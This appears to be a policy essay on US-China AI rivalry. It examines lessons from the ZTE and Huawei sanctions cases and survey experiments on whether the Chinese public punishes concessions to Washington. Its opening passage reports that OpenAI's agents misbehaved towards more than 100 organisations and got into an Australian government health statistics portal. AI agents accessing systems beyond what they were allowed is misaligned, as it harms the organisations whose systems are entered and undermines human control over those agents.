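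The lock-in argument concerns China's position relative to America's and leaves out accidents that would harm both. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents misbehaved towards them, according to Parrack, and the agents got into an Australian government health statistics portal. Chinese networks are not obviously safer from American agents than Australian networks are. The *Global Times* warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so its editors accept that the danger exists, at least when arguing against exclusion.

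Chinese developers may be close to dangerous AI capabilities even though they are behind in compute. According to ChinaTalk, they have gained most from American models in agentic coding, where AI writes and runs software with little supervision, and are closest to the American frontier there. The same skill could help a model build its successor or attack other computers. There is also evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, which leaves less time to find problems.

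If AI is starting to improve itself, China may have more to fear from continuing the race than from a limit on capability. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. That advantage would matter more as AI took over more of the research. A country that expects to fall further behind could gain from a freeze, even one that kept it in second place. But this will not persuade officials who think that self-improvement is mostly American hype, or that China will catch up through better chips and wider use of AI.

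A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models the contest as a two-player game. The players' choices depend on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, that outcome ends if the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. The model simplifies how real governments behave, but if it is roughly right, good evidence about accidents would do more to change Beijing's mind than tighter export controls. By the newspaper's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

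## What ZTE and Huawei taught Beijing and the Chinese public

In 2018 and 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. ZTE accepted Washington's terms, which put an American monitor inside the company, and was buying American parts again within three months. Huawei ruled out such terms, lost much of its phone business, and returned in 2023 with a phone that ran on a Chinese-made chip. The popular lesson in China is that a company that yields to Washington ends up under American supervision, while one that holds out recovers. People who believe this have reason to distrust AI safety commitments that resemble ZTE's settlement, especially commitments to disclosure and inspection.

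### The order that stopped ZTE

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment and was partly state-owned. In March 2017 it admitted supplying Iran with networks containing American parts, shipping equipment to North Korea and lying to investigators. Its penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year ban on buying American technology, on condition that ZTE told the truth from then on.

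ZTE had told American officials that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE sent the letters of reprimand only after BIS asked for proof in February 2018, and all but one of those employees had received their bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" over a few bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had been just as reckless in early 2016, when it assigned a team of employees to destroy evidence about Iran, each of whom would owe it 1 million yuan for talking.

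BIS imposed the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE could not make its products without parts from American suppliers such as Qualcomm and Intel. In less than four weeks its supply of parts ran out, and it told investors that it had ceased its "major operating activities", as Fortune (2018) reported.

Chinese newspapers at first blamed Washington. *Global Times* wrote that American supply was unreliable and that the United States might use the same tool more widely, as it later did. *China Daily* reported that people in the industry believed Washington had timed the ban to gain leverage in the trade war, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. ‘Stifling’ Chinese Tech, State Media Says After ZTE Ban* (2018). Both called for self-reliance, as did the series on 35 missing technologies that began that month.

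Beijing made clear that it would not hold trade talks unless they covered ZTE, according to CSIS's *ZTE, the Telecom Wars, and Cyber Spies*. Xi also raised the matter with Trump personally. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, explaining, "Too many jobs in China lost". He later told reporters that Xi had asked him to look into the case and that he was doing Xi a favour, Xu Klein reported in *Donald Trump says US reconsiders ZTE penalties as favour to Xi Jinping*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it "highly commends" the decision.

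American officials had presented the ban as punishment for lying, but the president treated it as something he could trade. That December he told Reuters that he would intervene in the case against Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, if it helped get a trade deal. Chinese officials who suspected that American legal cases were bargaining chips now had good evidence that they were right.

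### What ZTE signed

ZTE and BIS signed a new agreement on 7 June 2018. The main terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* were these:

- ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, a blocked account from which BIS could take the money if ZTE broke the terms. With its 2017 payments, the total was $2.29 billion.
- ZTE replaced its entire board, and that of a subsidiary, within 30 days. It also dismissed everyone at or above the rank of senior vice president, unless BIS made an exception.
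- For ten years ZTE must pay for a "special compliance coordinator", whom BIS selects, and a staff of at least six. They may see all personnel, records, systems and facilities that bear on compliance. If ZTE objects to something they do, BIS decides.
- American officials may check inside China how ZTE uses American goods. Such checks normally follow an understanding between the US Commerce Department and China's Commerce Ministry, but the agreement exempted most checks on ZTE from it.
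- ZTE may not publicly deny the allegations. It had to consult American officials before issuing any press release about the settlement, and to hold two public symposia in China on obeying American export rules.
- BIS can impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE breaks the terms.

BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion*, 2018). The following month, it chose Roscoe Howard, a former US attorney in Washington, as the coordinator.

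This may be the nearest thing to a precedent for American inspection of a Chinese technology company, and Beijing allowed it, though it did not sign the agreement. ZTE could withhold Chinese state secrets if it listed the documents and asked Beijing to release them. According to the agreement, the company had handed over earlier papers after the Chinese government "did not object". Under a similar AI agreement, companies could accept monitors while Beijing reserved a right to keep secrets. However, ZTE was being punished for crimes it had admitted, and its factories had stopped. A Chinese AI developer that had broken no law would have much less reason to sign.

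The publicity terms made ZTE's settlement more humiliating than it needed to be. In 2001 Beijing could end the dispute over the American spy plane by telling the Chinese public that Washington had apologised, but ZTE signed away its right to give a more favourable account of its case. Michigan Public (2018) reports that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross then boasted on television that the settlement had brought a $17 billion company "to its knees".

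American officials could draw their own lesson from ZTE, which lied to them while it was on probation for earlier false statements. They would probably cite the case if Beijing offered to report its developers' compute but refused to let anyone check the figures.

### How China judged the settlement

When Trump first intervened in May, Chinese media presented the move as a victory for Beijing's tough response to American threats, the South China Morning Post reported. That claim became hard to maintain once the terms were public.

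In June the state broadcaster turned against ZTE, calling it a "giant infant" that had used its own business interests to coerce the government into helping it, according to The Diplomat. The broadcaster said that ZTE had despised foreign laws and deserved the consequences, and that the government had rescued it for the sake of its 80,000 employees and its suppliers' workers. Xinhua and many other outlets republished the commentary. The Diplomat took the change of tone to mean that the leadership had decided to settle its trade dispute with Washington even if it had to give up a lot.

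This is good evidence that Beijing can restrain nationalism when it wants a deal. Although an American agency had dismissed the management of a partly state-owned Chinese company, official media told the public to be angry with the company. *Caution as 'trade terrorist' coming to town*, an opinion piece published by CGTN, China's international state television channel, had a headline that was rude about the Americans but blamed ZTE for knowingly breaking American law. Chinese business academics told the South China Morning Post that companies hoping to expand abroad should take compliance more seriously (Dai, *Chinese academics say ZTE case should kill old notion of ‘breakable contracts’*).

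Resentment still surfaced. In late May, Xinhua wrote of ZTE on its WeChat account that the Americans had "almost stripped it alive", according to a summary in CCAS's *China-Economy*, though the first lesson it drew was that Chinese companies must not take chances with the law. Zhang Zhenhui, a ZTE executive vice president who lost his job under the settlement, wrote to staff that he had played no part in the violations and that leaving this way was "deeply humiliating". He hoped that Huawei, as a Chinese company, would "straighten up its spine", according to *Departing ZTE executive describes 'deep humiliation' in farewell letter* (Jiang, 2018). The letter soon circulated online.

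### Huawei under sanctions

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018, at Washington's request. American prosecutors accused her of bank fraud that helped Huawei evade sanctions on Iran, and Ren called the case politically motivated, according to Fortune (2019). Nine days after the arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Beijing denied that the detentions were connected to Meng's arrest, but few people outside China believed the denial.

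In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. A few days later, reporters asked Ren whether Huawei would settle as ZTE had. He said the company would not change its management at Washington's request or accept monitoring, according to BusinessTech's *Huawei CEO sees slight impact from US sanctions*. He expected growth to slow only a little. Huawei had prepared substitutes, which he called "spare tires", for the American parts in its most advanced products. He accepted that some minor products that had no substitutes would disappear (Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media*).

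Ren was right about 2019, when Huawei's revenue grew by 19%. But Huawei's main backup, its chip-design unit HiSilicon, depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its best chips. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, including those that TSMC made. Huawei could still have bought other companies' chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in mid-September.

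Huawei had briefly been the world's largest seller of smartphones that spring. In November it sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group of buyers that included a state-owned company in Shenzhen, so that Honor could buy chips again. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

### Meng's return

Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver, wearing an electronic ankle tag. On 24 September 2021 she reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which American prosecutors would drop the charges if she kept to its terms. She pleaded not guilty but agreed to a statement that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. She flew home that day, and China released Kovrig and Spavor.

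State television broadcast Meng Wanzhou's arrival in Shenzhen live. She stepped out in a red dress and thanked the party and the motherland, and a crowd sang patriotic songs. Official media presented her return as a national victory. They stressed that she had not pleaded guilty, and said much less about the statement she had signed or about the two Canadians China had detained.

The American Justice Department instead emphasised Meng Wanzhou's admission. As in the spy plane dispute, neither government had to admit yielding. The most celebrated moment of Huawei's resistance was therefore also a negotiated compromise. Beijing could present it as a success much more easily than ZTE's settlement because it gave no American official authority over anything in China.

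### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without warning on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Her department had written the rules meant to stop Huawei from making such a phone. Huawei did not explain the timing, and it could have been a coincidence, but few Chinese internet users thought so. Some circulated mock advertisements presenting Raimondo as the phone's brand ambassador. *Global Times* called the phone proof that American pressure had failed.

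Huawei said almost nothing about the processor, so engineers bought phones and took them apart. TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses electronics, identified the processor as the Kirin 9000S, which HiSilicon had designed. SMIC had made it in China using a 7-nanometre process, well beyond what American controls were meant to allow Chinese plants to achieve. Users found that the phone reached 5G speeds.

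The teardowns did not support the claim that Huawei no longer depended on foreign technology. TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. SMIC had also relied on foreign chipmaking machines. TechInsights found memory chips from South Korea's SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions. The Japanese firm Fomalhaut estimated that Chinese parts made up 47% of the phone's components by value, up from 29% in a similar Huawei model three years earlier but still less than half.

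A teardown also cannot show what share of SMIC's chips worked. Raimondo said in September 2023 that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. In April 2024 she argued that the chip was years behind American ones and that this showed the controls were working. Both governments could cite the same phone as evidence that they were right. But the phone sold well, and by early 2024 the research firm Canalys again ranked Huawei first in the Chinese market.

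### Would ZTE have done better to hold out?

Huawei and ZTE were very different companies, which the popular comparison overlooks. In 2018 Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan on research and development, nearly as much as ZTE's entire revenue the year before. Huawei had its own chip unit, while ZTE relied far more on foreign suppliers. Caixin Global pointed out these differences in *Geopolitics of ZTE Case Offer Clues to Likely Outcome for Huawei-Washington Clash* (2019), a week after the Entity List order, but still thought Huawei might well follow ZTE's path. At the time, holding out did not look like the obvious choice it seems today.

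Huawei also faced a milder measure at first. The ban on ZTE covered nearly everything at once, whereas the Entity List allowed BIS to license some sales to Huawei. Huawei had a year to stockpile chips before the 2020 rules, and even after those rules BIS let Qualcomm sell it processors for 4G phones. If Washington had treated Huawei in May 2019 as it had treated ZTE, Ren might have been less confident.

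Huawei may never have had the option of submitting. BIS had punished ZTE for specific violations and could set terms for a settlement. Ross described Huawei as a danger to national security, and a fine would not have changed that. Trump suggested in May 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei, but the United States never published an offer like the one ZTE received. Ren gave up little by refusing American monitors if Washington was not offering to lift the restrictions in return.

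Holding out was expensive, and the Chinese state covered part of the cost. Huawei lost Google's services in 2019 and could not sell many phones in Europe without them. Its business there never fully recovered. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state funding to build chip plants. The estimate comes from Huawei's competitors and their suppliers, so it may be too high. Still, few Chinese companies could expect anything close to that much support. The Straits Times describes Huawei as now a "national champion" with the task of catching up with Nvidia.

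Meanwhile, ZTE survived because it submitted. It lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018 but made a profit of 5 billion the next year, and in May 2019 Caixin Global's *What Huawei Founder Told the Chinese Media This Week* (2019) already described it as "in recovery mode". By 2023 its revenue was well above its level before the ban. However, BIS can reimpose the ban until June 2028, and the monitors have been a burden.

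Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, shows what can happen to a company that neither submits nor has Huawei's resources, though Chinese accounts of endurance seldom mention it. In October 2018 BIS put it on the Entity List, while American prosecutors accused it of stealing trade secrets. Its American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and its production plans collapsed within months. An American judge acquitted the company in February 2024, but by then it had lost its chance to become the major memory producer Beijing had planned.

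These cases support the narrower lesson that a company can hold out if it has substitutes for American parts and a government willing to fund it in the meantime. This is much closer to the self-reliance doctrine than to a rule about national pride. It also suggests that Beijing would be most willing to accept monitoring of an AI developer that had no other way to survive. Beijing has been spending heavily since 2018 to avoid that position.

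### Did the trade war make Chinese people trust Americans less?

Trump's 2018 tariffs affected far more Chinese people than the two companies' troubles did. In *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization*, Sha (2023) tested whether people in the places that traded most with the United States became more distrustful of Americans.

The main data came from the China Family Panel Studies, which interviews the same people every two years and asks them to rate their trust in Americans from 0 to 10. The average answer between 2012 and 2018 was only 2.42. Sha measured each city's exposure to the trade war as its total trade with the United States divided by its GDP. He then compared how individuals' trust changed after the trade war began in more and less exposed cities. This removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of changes that affected the whole country equally. A second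 version measured exposure by the American tariffs, weighted by the industries in which each city's people had worked in 2010.

Trust in Americans fell slightly further in the more exposed cities. In a city more exposed than 90% of the others, the fall attributable to the trade war was 0.04 standard deviations by the trade measure and 0.07 by the tariff measure. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In Dongguan, a manufacturing city that depends heavily on American customers, it was about 0.16. Before the trade war, people in exposed cities had trusted Americans more than other Chinese did, so the change mostly brought them closer to everyone else.

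The result passed two checks. Trust had not been falling faster in the exposed cities before 2018, and residents there did not lose trust in strangers, as they might have if hard times had made them suspicious of everyone.

Sha also found a larger effect on nationalism, of between 0.28 and 0.44 standard deviations in a highly exposed province. He measured nationalism by asking how proud people were to be Chinese, whether they put strong defence first among national goals and whether they would fight for their country. This finding is less reliable because it rests on two surveys of different people, in 2013 and 2018, which did not let Sha check whether nationalism was already rising faster in highly exposed provinces.

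The average tariff increase reduced wages by about 9.5% and employment by about 2.4%. Men, less educated people and factory workers were more likely to lose their jobs, but they did not lose more trust in Americans than their neighbours. Sha concludes that people were reacting to what happened to their city, not just to what happened to them. People in exposed cities also searched more for news about the trade war on Baidu, China's main search engine, where state media supplied more than half of the most popular results that Sha found.

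Most of the interviews took place in July and August 2018, just after ZTE reopened and before Meng's arrest, so the study cannot measure the effect of Huawei's troubles. It would also miss most of the effect of ZTE's troubles, because people all over China heard about them and Sha's method removes nationwide changes. When he added the 2020 survey, the effect on trust was about three times as large, but by then the two governments were also fighting over Huawei, human rights and the origins of Covid-19.

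## Does the Chinese public punish a government that backs down?

Sha measured how Chinese people felt about Americans, but Beijing has more reason to care how they would feel about their own government if it gave way to Americans. Experiments since 2014 suggest that many would think less of it, at least when answering a survey. But they object to some concessions much more than others, and the same concession can gain or lose support depending on the reason for it.

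### How to measure an audience cost

Weiss's theory of protest starts from audience costs, the support that leaders lose at home by backing down from a public stand. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs make threats more believable, because a leader who would suffer for dropping a threat has a reason to carry it out. Most scholars expected elected leaders to suffer more than autocrats. Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that autocrats could face audience costs too, if people at home disliked backing down and could punish the leader for it, and if foreigners could see that risk.

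Past crises are a poor guide to the size of these costs. Leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid making threats they might have to drop, so the most costly retreats rarely happen. Researchers get round this by inventing a crisis:

1. They write several versions of a short story about a dispute. In one the government stays out, and in another it makes a threat and then does nothing.
2. A computer assigns each respondent to one version at random, so the groups should be alike in everything else.
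3. All respondents rate how the government handled the dispute.
4. The researchers subtract one group's disapproval from the other's. If 30% disapprove of staying out and 42% disapprove of the empty threat, the audience cost is 12 percentage points.

This comparison measures how much the public punishes a government for breaking its word, because in both versions the government ends up doing nothing. Beijing faces a broader problem with American demands, since people may resent a concession to Washington even if their leaders never promised to refuse it. Some experiments in China measure anger at a broken promise and others measure anger at the concession itself, and their results differ.

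### Threats that Beijing does not carry out

In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen (2018) repeated a well-known American experiment in China. They surveyed 3,261 adults from an online panel in February and October 2014. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. Some read that China had stayed out, and others read that it had threatened the invader and then backed down.

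An empty verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 points among Chinese respondents, compared with 16 in the original American study. The two Chinese surveys gave estimates of 5.6 and 14 points, and the smaller one could have been due to chance. Americans punished a retreat more heavily the further their president had gone, by up to 32 points if American soldiers had died. Chinese respondents didn't follow this pattern. Backing down raised their disapproval by only about 7 points if China had displayed or used force without losing anyone, and by 13 if Chinese soldiers had died. Li and Chen suspect that people gave the government some credit for using its military at all.

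Chinese respondents may have found the story odd, since Beijing officially opposes intervening in other countries. In May 2015 Li and Chen therefore gave 2,114 people a more realistic story about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when China broke a promise to take part, or withdrew halfway, than when it had never joined. Of the 256 people who gave a usable explanation for their disapproval, 62% mentioned damage to China's international reputation or credibility. When Li and Chen asked everyone about national reputation, 78% of those who answered said countries must keep their commitments. These answers suggest that public opinion might make it slightly harder for Beijing to abandon an agreement it had signed.

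In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe report two national experiments with Chinese internet users, run between October 2015 and March 2016. One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded participants of recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. Participants disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out.

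Beijing's reply to the remote-access rule in November 2026 was closer to bluster, because it threatened countermeasures without saying what they would be. If people judge chip disputes as they judge maritime ones, the government probably lost little public support by extending the suspension of the minerals ban a week later, even among those who noticed.

### Reminders of national humiliation

Weiss and Dafoe also tested whether historical memory makes people demand a tougher policy. Respondents who read reminders of China's humiliation by foreign powers between the 1840s and 1940s were more likely to approve of the government's current foreign policy (Weiss 2016, *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*).

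This fits poorly with the view that the memory of humiliation prevents compromise. If that memory mainly made people impatient for revenge, reminders of it should have lowered their satisfaction with a government that had not settled its disputes. Instead, approval rose, perhaps because the reminders made people rally behind their leaders or made today's government look strong compared with the Qing dynasty. Approval also rose when respondents read that restraint now would bring success later.

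By contrast, disapproval rose after respondents read that the United States had recently flown B-52 bombers through China's declared air zone in the East China Sea and ignored Chinese warnings about surveillance flights. Reminders of humiliation seem to help the party only when it can claim to have ended that humiliation. An unpopular concession to Washington would also be recent, so invoking the Opium Wars might not protect the government from criticism over it.

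Li and Chen's results by age also raise doubts about whether patriotic education led young people to hold the government to a stricter nationalist standard. An empty threat or abandoned intervention raised disapproval by 14 points among respondents aged 30 and over, but by only 4.9 points among younger respondents, who had grown up with the patriotic education campaign. Li and Chen think the campaign may have made young people less critical of the government, though they might have been more forgiving for other reasons.

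### How the reason for a concession changes its cost

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, came closest to testing whether people mind a concession more when it looks like yielding to Washington. In 2015 they presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They measured how much people approved of a leader who made concessions, and compared this baseline with approval when the leader backed down in one of these ways:

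- pledging to use economic sanctions against Japan instead of force;
- saying that China is a peaceful nation;
- citing the harm that conflict would do to China's development;
- accepting mediation by the United Nations;
- backing down in the face of American military threats.

The first four raised approval above the baseline, but American threats lowered it below. The drop was especially large among nationalists and hawks, people who generally prefer a tougher foreign policy. Quek and Johnston concluded that American efforts to force China to back down by making a crisis more damaging might instead make it harder for its leaders to do so.

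The appeals to peace and development are the clearest evidence that the reason for a concession matters, since they change the leader's explanation more than China's actions. Sanctions, by contrast, would still hurt Japan, and respondents may have expected UN mediation to produce a better settlement. In Weiss and Dafoe's surveys, about 60% expected international arbitration of China's territorial disputes to bring a total or partial victory. A majority supported arbitration, and Weiss thought this optimism might be why. Support for a neutral body could fall quickly if it ruled against China.

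Quek and Johnston's exception matters for AI because Beijing would have trouble presenting a safety commitment as its own choice if Washington had just threatened more chip controls. But they tested threats of military force, and people may react less strongly to economic pressure.

Foreign pressure can also reduce support for a hard line. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found that Western military actions over Ukraine lowered Chinese support for invading Taiwan. Those actions made almost no difference to support for lesser forms of military coercion, and Western economic penalties on Russia had only a marginal effect. Respondents were reacting to pressure on Russia, however, so no one was asking their own leaders to yield.

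### Giving in to American tariffs

"External Coercion and Public Support", the first paper in Yue's Yale dissertation *Harnessing the Masses* (2021), tested concessions under economic pressure with two online surveys during the trade war. The first, in August 2018, had 2,110 usable responses and came just before Washington put tariffs on another $200 billion of Chinese goods. The second, in January 2019, had 1,398 responses, 1,012 of them from people who had also answered in August. By January those tariffs were in force and the two governments were negotiating again.

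In August, respondents read one of four endings to the dispute and rated the government's strategy from 1 to 5. The simplest ending, in which China made concessions in the talks without having promised to resist, served as the baseline. The others compared with it as follows:

- China publicly promised to stand firm but made concessions in the talks. Approval was 0.09 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.
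- China promised to stand firm, walked out, suffered the new tariffs and then made concessions. Approval was 0.14 points lower.
- China promised to stand firm and did so, although the tariffs stayed. Approval was about half a point higher.

Breaking a promise therefore did not in itself measurably harm the government. Li and Chen's respondents compared an empty threat with staying out of somebody else's war, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. Yue's respondents compared two ways of giving in to the United States, and may have thought that a government that was going to give in might as well talk tough first. The government they liked least was one that let the country suffer the tariffs and then gave in anyway.

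In January, standing firm still won more approval than conceding, by 0.40 points. In August, the gap between the two most similar endings had been 0.63. Some of the drop may reflect changes in wording, since the January version did not mention a promise.

Yue also asked respondents how tough China would look to foreigners and how the outcome would affect its economy, then estimated how much each judgement contributed to the gap in approval. The table gives the January estimates for standing firm compared with conceding, in points on the five-point scale. Yue split the sample in half by hostility towards the United States.

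| Respondents | Effect through China's reputation for toughness | Effect through economic losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | +0.48 | −0.20 |
| More hostile half | +0.75 | −0.12 |
| Less hostile half | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Among the less hostile half, the two effects cancelled out, so these respondents were about as satisfied with a concession as with standing firm. In August, economic losses had hardly affected either half's choice between holding out and conceding after the tariffs. Respondents seem to have taken the cost of the trade war more seriously after living with it for a few months.

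The estimates in the table are less reliable than the gaps in approval because Yue could randomly assign the endings but not people's opinions about toughness or the economy. Someone who already liked the government's strategy might have called it tough for that reason. Yue's checks suggested that such problems were unlikely to overturn the results.

The experiment probably also overstates how harshly the public would punish a real concession. In every scenario where China gave in, respondents read that the United States was "very satisfied with China's concessions". Chinese state media would be unlikely to report a settlement in those words. In 2018, they initially described Trump's intervention over ZTE as a success for Beijing.

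Yue also analysed more than 500,000 Weibo posts about the trade war from 2018. Posts about China's resolve and American bullying were no more common after the ZTE ban than in the weeks before it, and in some periods they were less common. Posts about negotiation and compromise jumped during the first round of talks and again when the two governments announced a meeting between Trump and Xi. Foreign Ministry statements and *Global Times* editorials softened too, so users may have been following the official tone, or censors may have removed angrier posts. Still, Yue found clear differences between what users and officials wrote about, which suggests that the state did not fully control the discussion.

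### American restrictions and support for cooperation

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, instead tested whether American trade barriers made Chinese people less willing to trade. They ran three online experiments of about 3,000 people each. Some respondents first read a factual reminder that the United States had raised trade barriers. Everyone then said, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether China should raise or lower its own barriers.

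In all three surveys, the reminder lowered support for open trade by about 0.7 to 0.9 points. The table shows the share of respondents who wanted higher Chinese barriers.

| Survey | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 2019 | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% |

The largest change came between the first two surveys, even among people who read no reminder. In May 2019 Trump had raised tariffs and the Commerce Department had put Huawei on the Entity List. Different people answered each survey, so something else could have contributed to the change, but Steinberg and Tan found that neither the respondents' backgrounds nor their news habits explained it.

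People who followed the news closely were no more protectionist in general than other respondents, and in two of the surveys they supported trade more. The *People's Daily* was also still praising free trade. This makes it unlikely that respondents were just repeating propaganda.

The two 2019 surveys included a similar experiment on technology. Respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms in general. In the trade experiments too, respondents became less favourable to trade with the world as a whole, and wanting to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the lost support. If the same reaction applies to agreements between governments, the remote-access rule may have made any technology agreement less popular in China, even one unrelated to chips.

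Steinberg and Tan also found that mentioning World Trade Organization rules reduced the hostility. In the second survey, some people read only about American tariffs, while others also read that retaliating would break those rules. Support for open trade was 0.4 points higher in the second group. Chinese respondents evidently gave some weight to rules their country had accepted, though not enough to cancel the effect of American behaviour.

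Steinberg and Tan's results show that American restrictions change which policies people want, so a leader who cooperated with Washington soon afterwards might disappoint them. The results do not measure an audience cost, because Steinberg and Tan did not ask what people thought of their government.

### What Chinese people told pollsters in 2025

The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey that the American non-profit ran with Emory University. They polled 2,506 adults through a Chinese survey company between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, using quotas to match the sample to the population by age, sex and region.

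If Washington started a trade war, 62% wanted China to retaliate even if this harmed the Chinese economy. The most popular method, which 66% supported, was restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers buy mainly from China. Respondents also chose among four responses to continued American limits on chip exports:

- 40% preferred restricting rare earth exports;
- 35% preferred investing more in China's own semiconductor industry;
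- 21% preferred getting round the limits through third countries;
- 4% preferred negotiating directly with the United States.

The shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to pick one answer, and the 96% who did not pick negotiating over chips do not necessarily oppose it. Someone who chose rare earth restrictions may have seen them as a way to start negotiations. Beijing had used those restrictions in 2025 and then reached a truce with Trump. In the same survey, 57% expected the two countries eventually to agree on a balanced trade deal with low tariffs on both sides, 29% expected Washington to make great concessions, and only 5% expected China to make them.

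Hostility to the United States did not stop people from seeing shared interests. According to the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, 73% called the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller survey that summer. Yet 68% thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, and 71% thought so about global security. These answers do not show whether respondents would accept any particular agreement between the two countries.

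The Carter Center had also worked with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs on an earlier telephone survey of 1,002 adults, from 25 April to 16 June 2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that only 17% considered the United States a friend, but 61% wanted Beijing to combine friendly cooperation with limiting American power, as appropriate. Another 23% preferred mainly cooperation, and 15% mainly limiting American power.

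On 12 May, while the interviews were under way, the two governments announced a trade agreement. Support for friendly cooperation was 18% among people interviewed before the announcement and 28% among those interviewed after it. The share who called the United States a friend rose from 13% to 20%. This suggests that the public can warm to cooperation within weeks, so a poll taken before an agreement may underestimate support for it afterwards. But the agreement reduced tariffs on both sides, so the change does not show how people would react to a one-sided Chinese concession.

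### How far to trust the answers

Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger, but if they all hold back equally, comparisons between experimental groups are still valid. In the first two of Li and Chen's surveys, 41% disapproved of what the government had done and 33% approved, so many respondents were willing to criticise it.

The more worrying possibility is that people feel safer making some criticisms than others. In *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev argues that posting hawkish comments online is safer than calling for engagement. If this caution carries over to surveys, people may feel free to call the government too soft but not too stubborn. The experiments would then exaggerate how much the public wants the government to stand firm.

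In two online surveys in 2021, Gueorguiev found people more moderate than Chinese social media suggests. Most saw relations with the United States as competitive but manageable, though fewer than 15% thought the two countries compatible and cooperative. People answering a private survey have less reason to perform for other users, and nationalist bloggers cannot drown them out.

Most of the experiments used online panels, which leave out much of the country. Two-thirds of Gueorguiev's respondents had a bachelor's degree, compared with 10% of Chinese internet users. Fewer than 1% were over 60, compared with about 10% of internet users. Yue's samples were mostly urban and fairly rich. Researchers reply that the government worries most about these people because they are the ones who discuss politics online. Steinberg and Tan found that reactions differed little by age, income or education,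 which eases the concern about sampling, but Li and Chen found a large difference by age.

The experiments also measure people's opinions only a few minutes after they read a paragraph, before friends, official newspapers or censors have had any influence. In an actual crisis, the government would explain itself for weeks.

None of these surveys reports a question about an AI safety agreement. Most of the experiments on backing down used military or territorial disputes, which are an imperfect substitute. Chinese schools teach children which islands belong to China, but nothing comparable about limits on the size of an AI training run. People with no firm opinion about such limits might accept the official explanation more readily, or they might judge the agreement mainly by their opinion of the United States. Yue's trade war surveys are probably a better guide than the military experiments,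 because respondents had to weigh national pride against economic harm. Even there, conceding brought immediate relief from tariffs, whereas an AI agreement would mostly reduce the risk of accidents that people have never experienced.

Researchers could adapt Quek and Johnston's design to test public reactions to a limit on AI training. Three groups would read that China had accepted the same limit, described as Xi's own proposal, a UN recommendation, or a response to an American threat of more chip controls. Differences between these groups would show how much the appearance of yielding matters. Comparing them with a fourth group, told that China had accepted no limit, would show how much people disliked the limit itself.

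### Could disapproval threaten the leadership?

An American president who loses 12 points of support may lose an election, but Xi doesn't face one, and nobody knows how much public disapproval it would take to weaken him. Li and Chen asked people who disapproved of the government's conduct what they would do. About 52% said they would forward other people's posts, 23% that they would write their own, and 24% that they would do nothing. Respondents may not do what they say in a survey, and censors can delete the posts. The survey didn't list street protest as an answer, and the three people who added details mentioned only talking to friends or colleagues.

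Yue's second paper gives another reason not to exaggerate the danger. It compared surveys from before and after the 2012 island dispute with Japan and the 2018–19 trade war. Hostility to foreigners rose moderately, but general support for the political system did not change. If conflict with foreigners brings the party so little lasting support, conceding to them may not do lasting damage either, though Yue did not test this.

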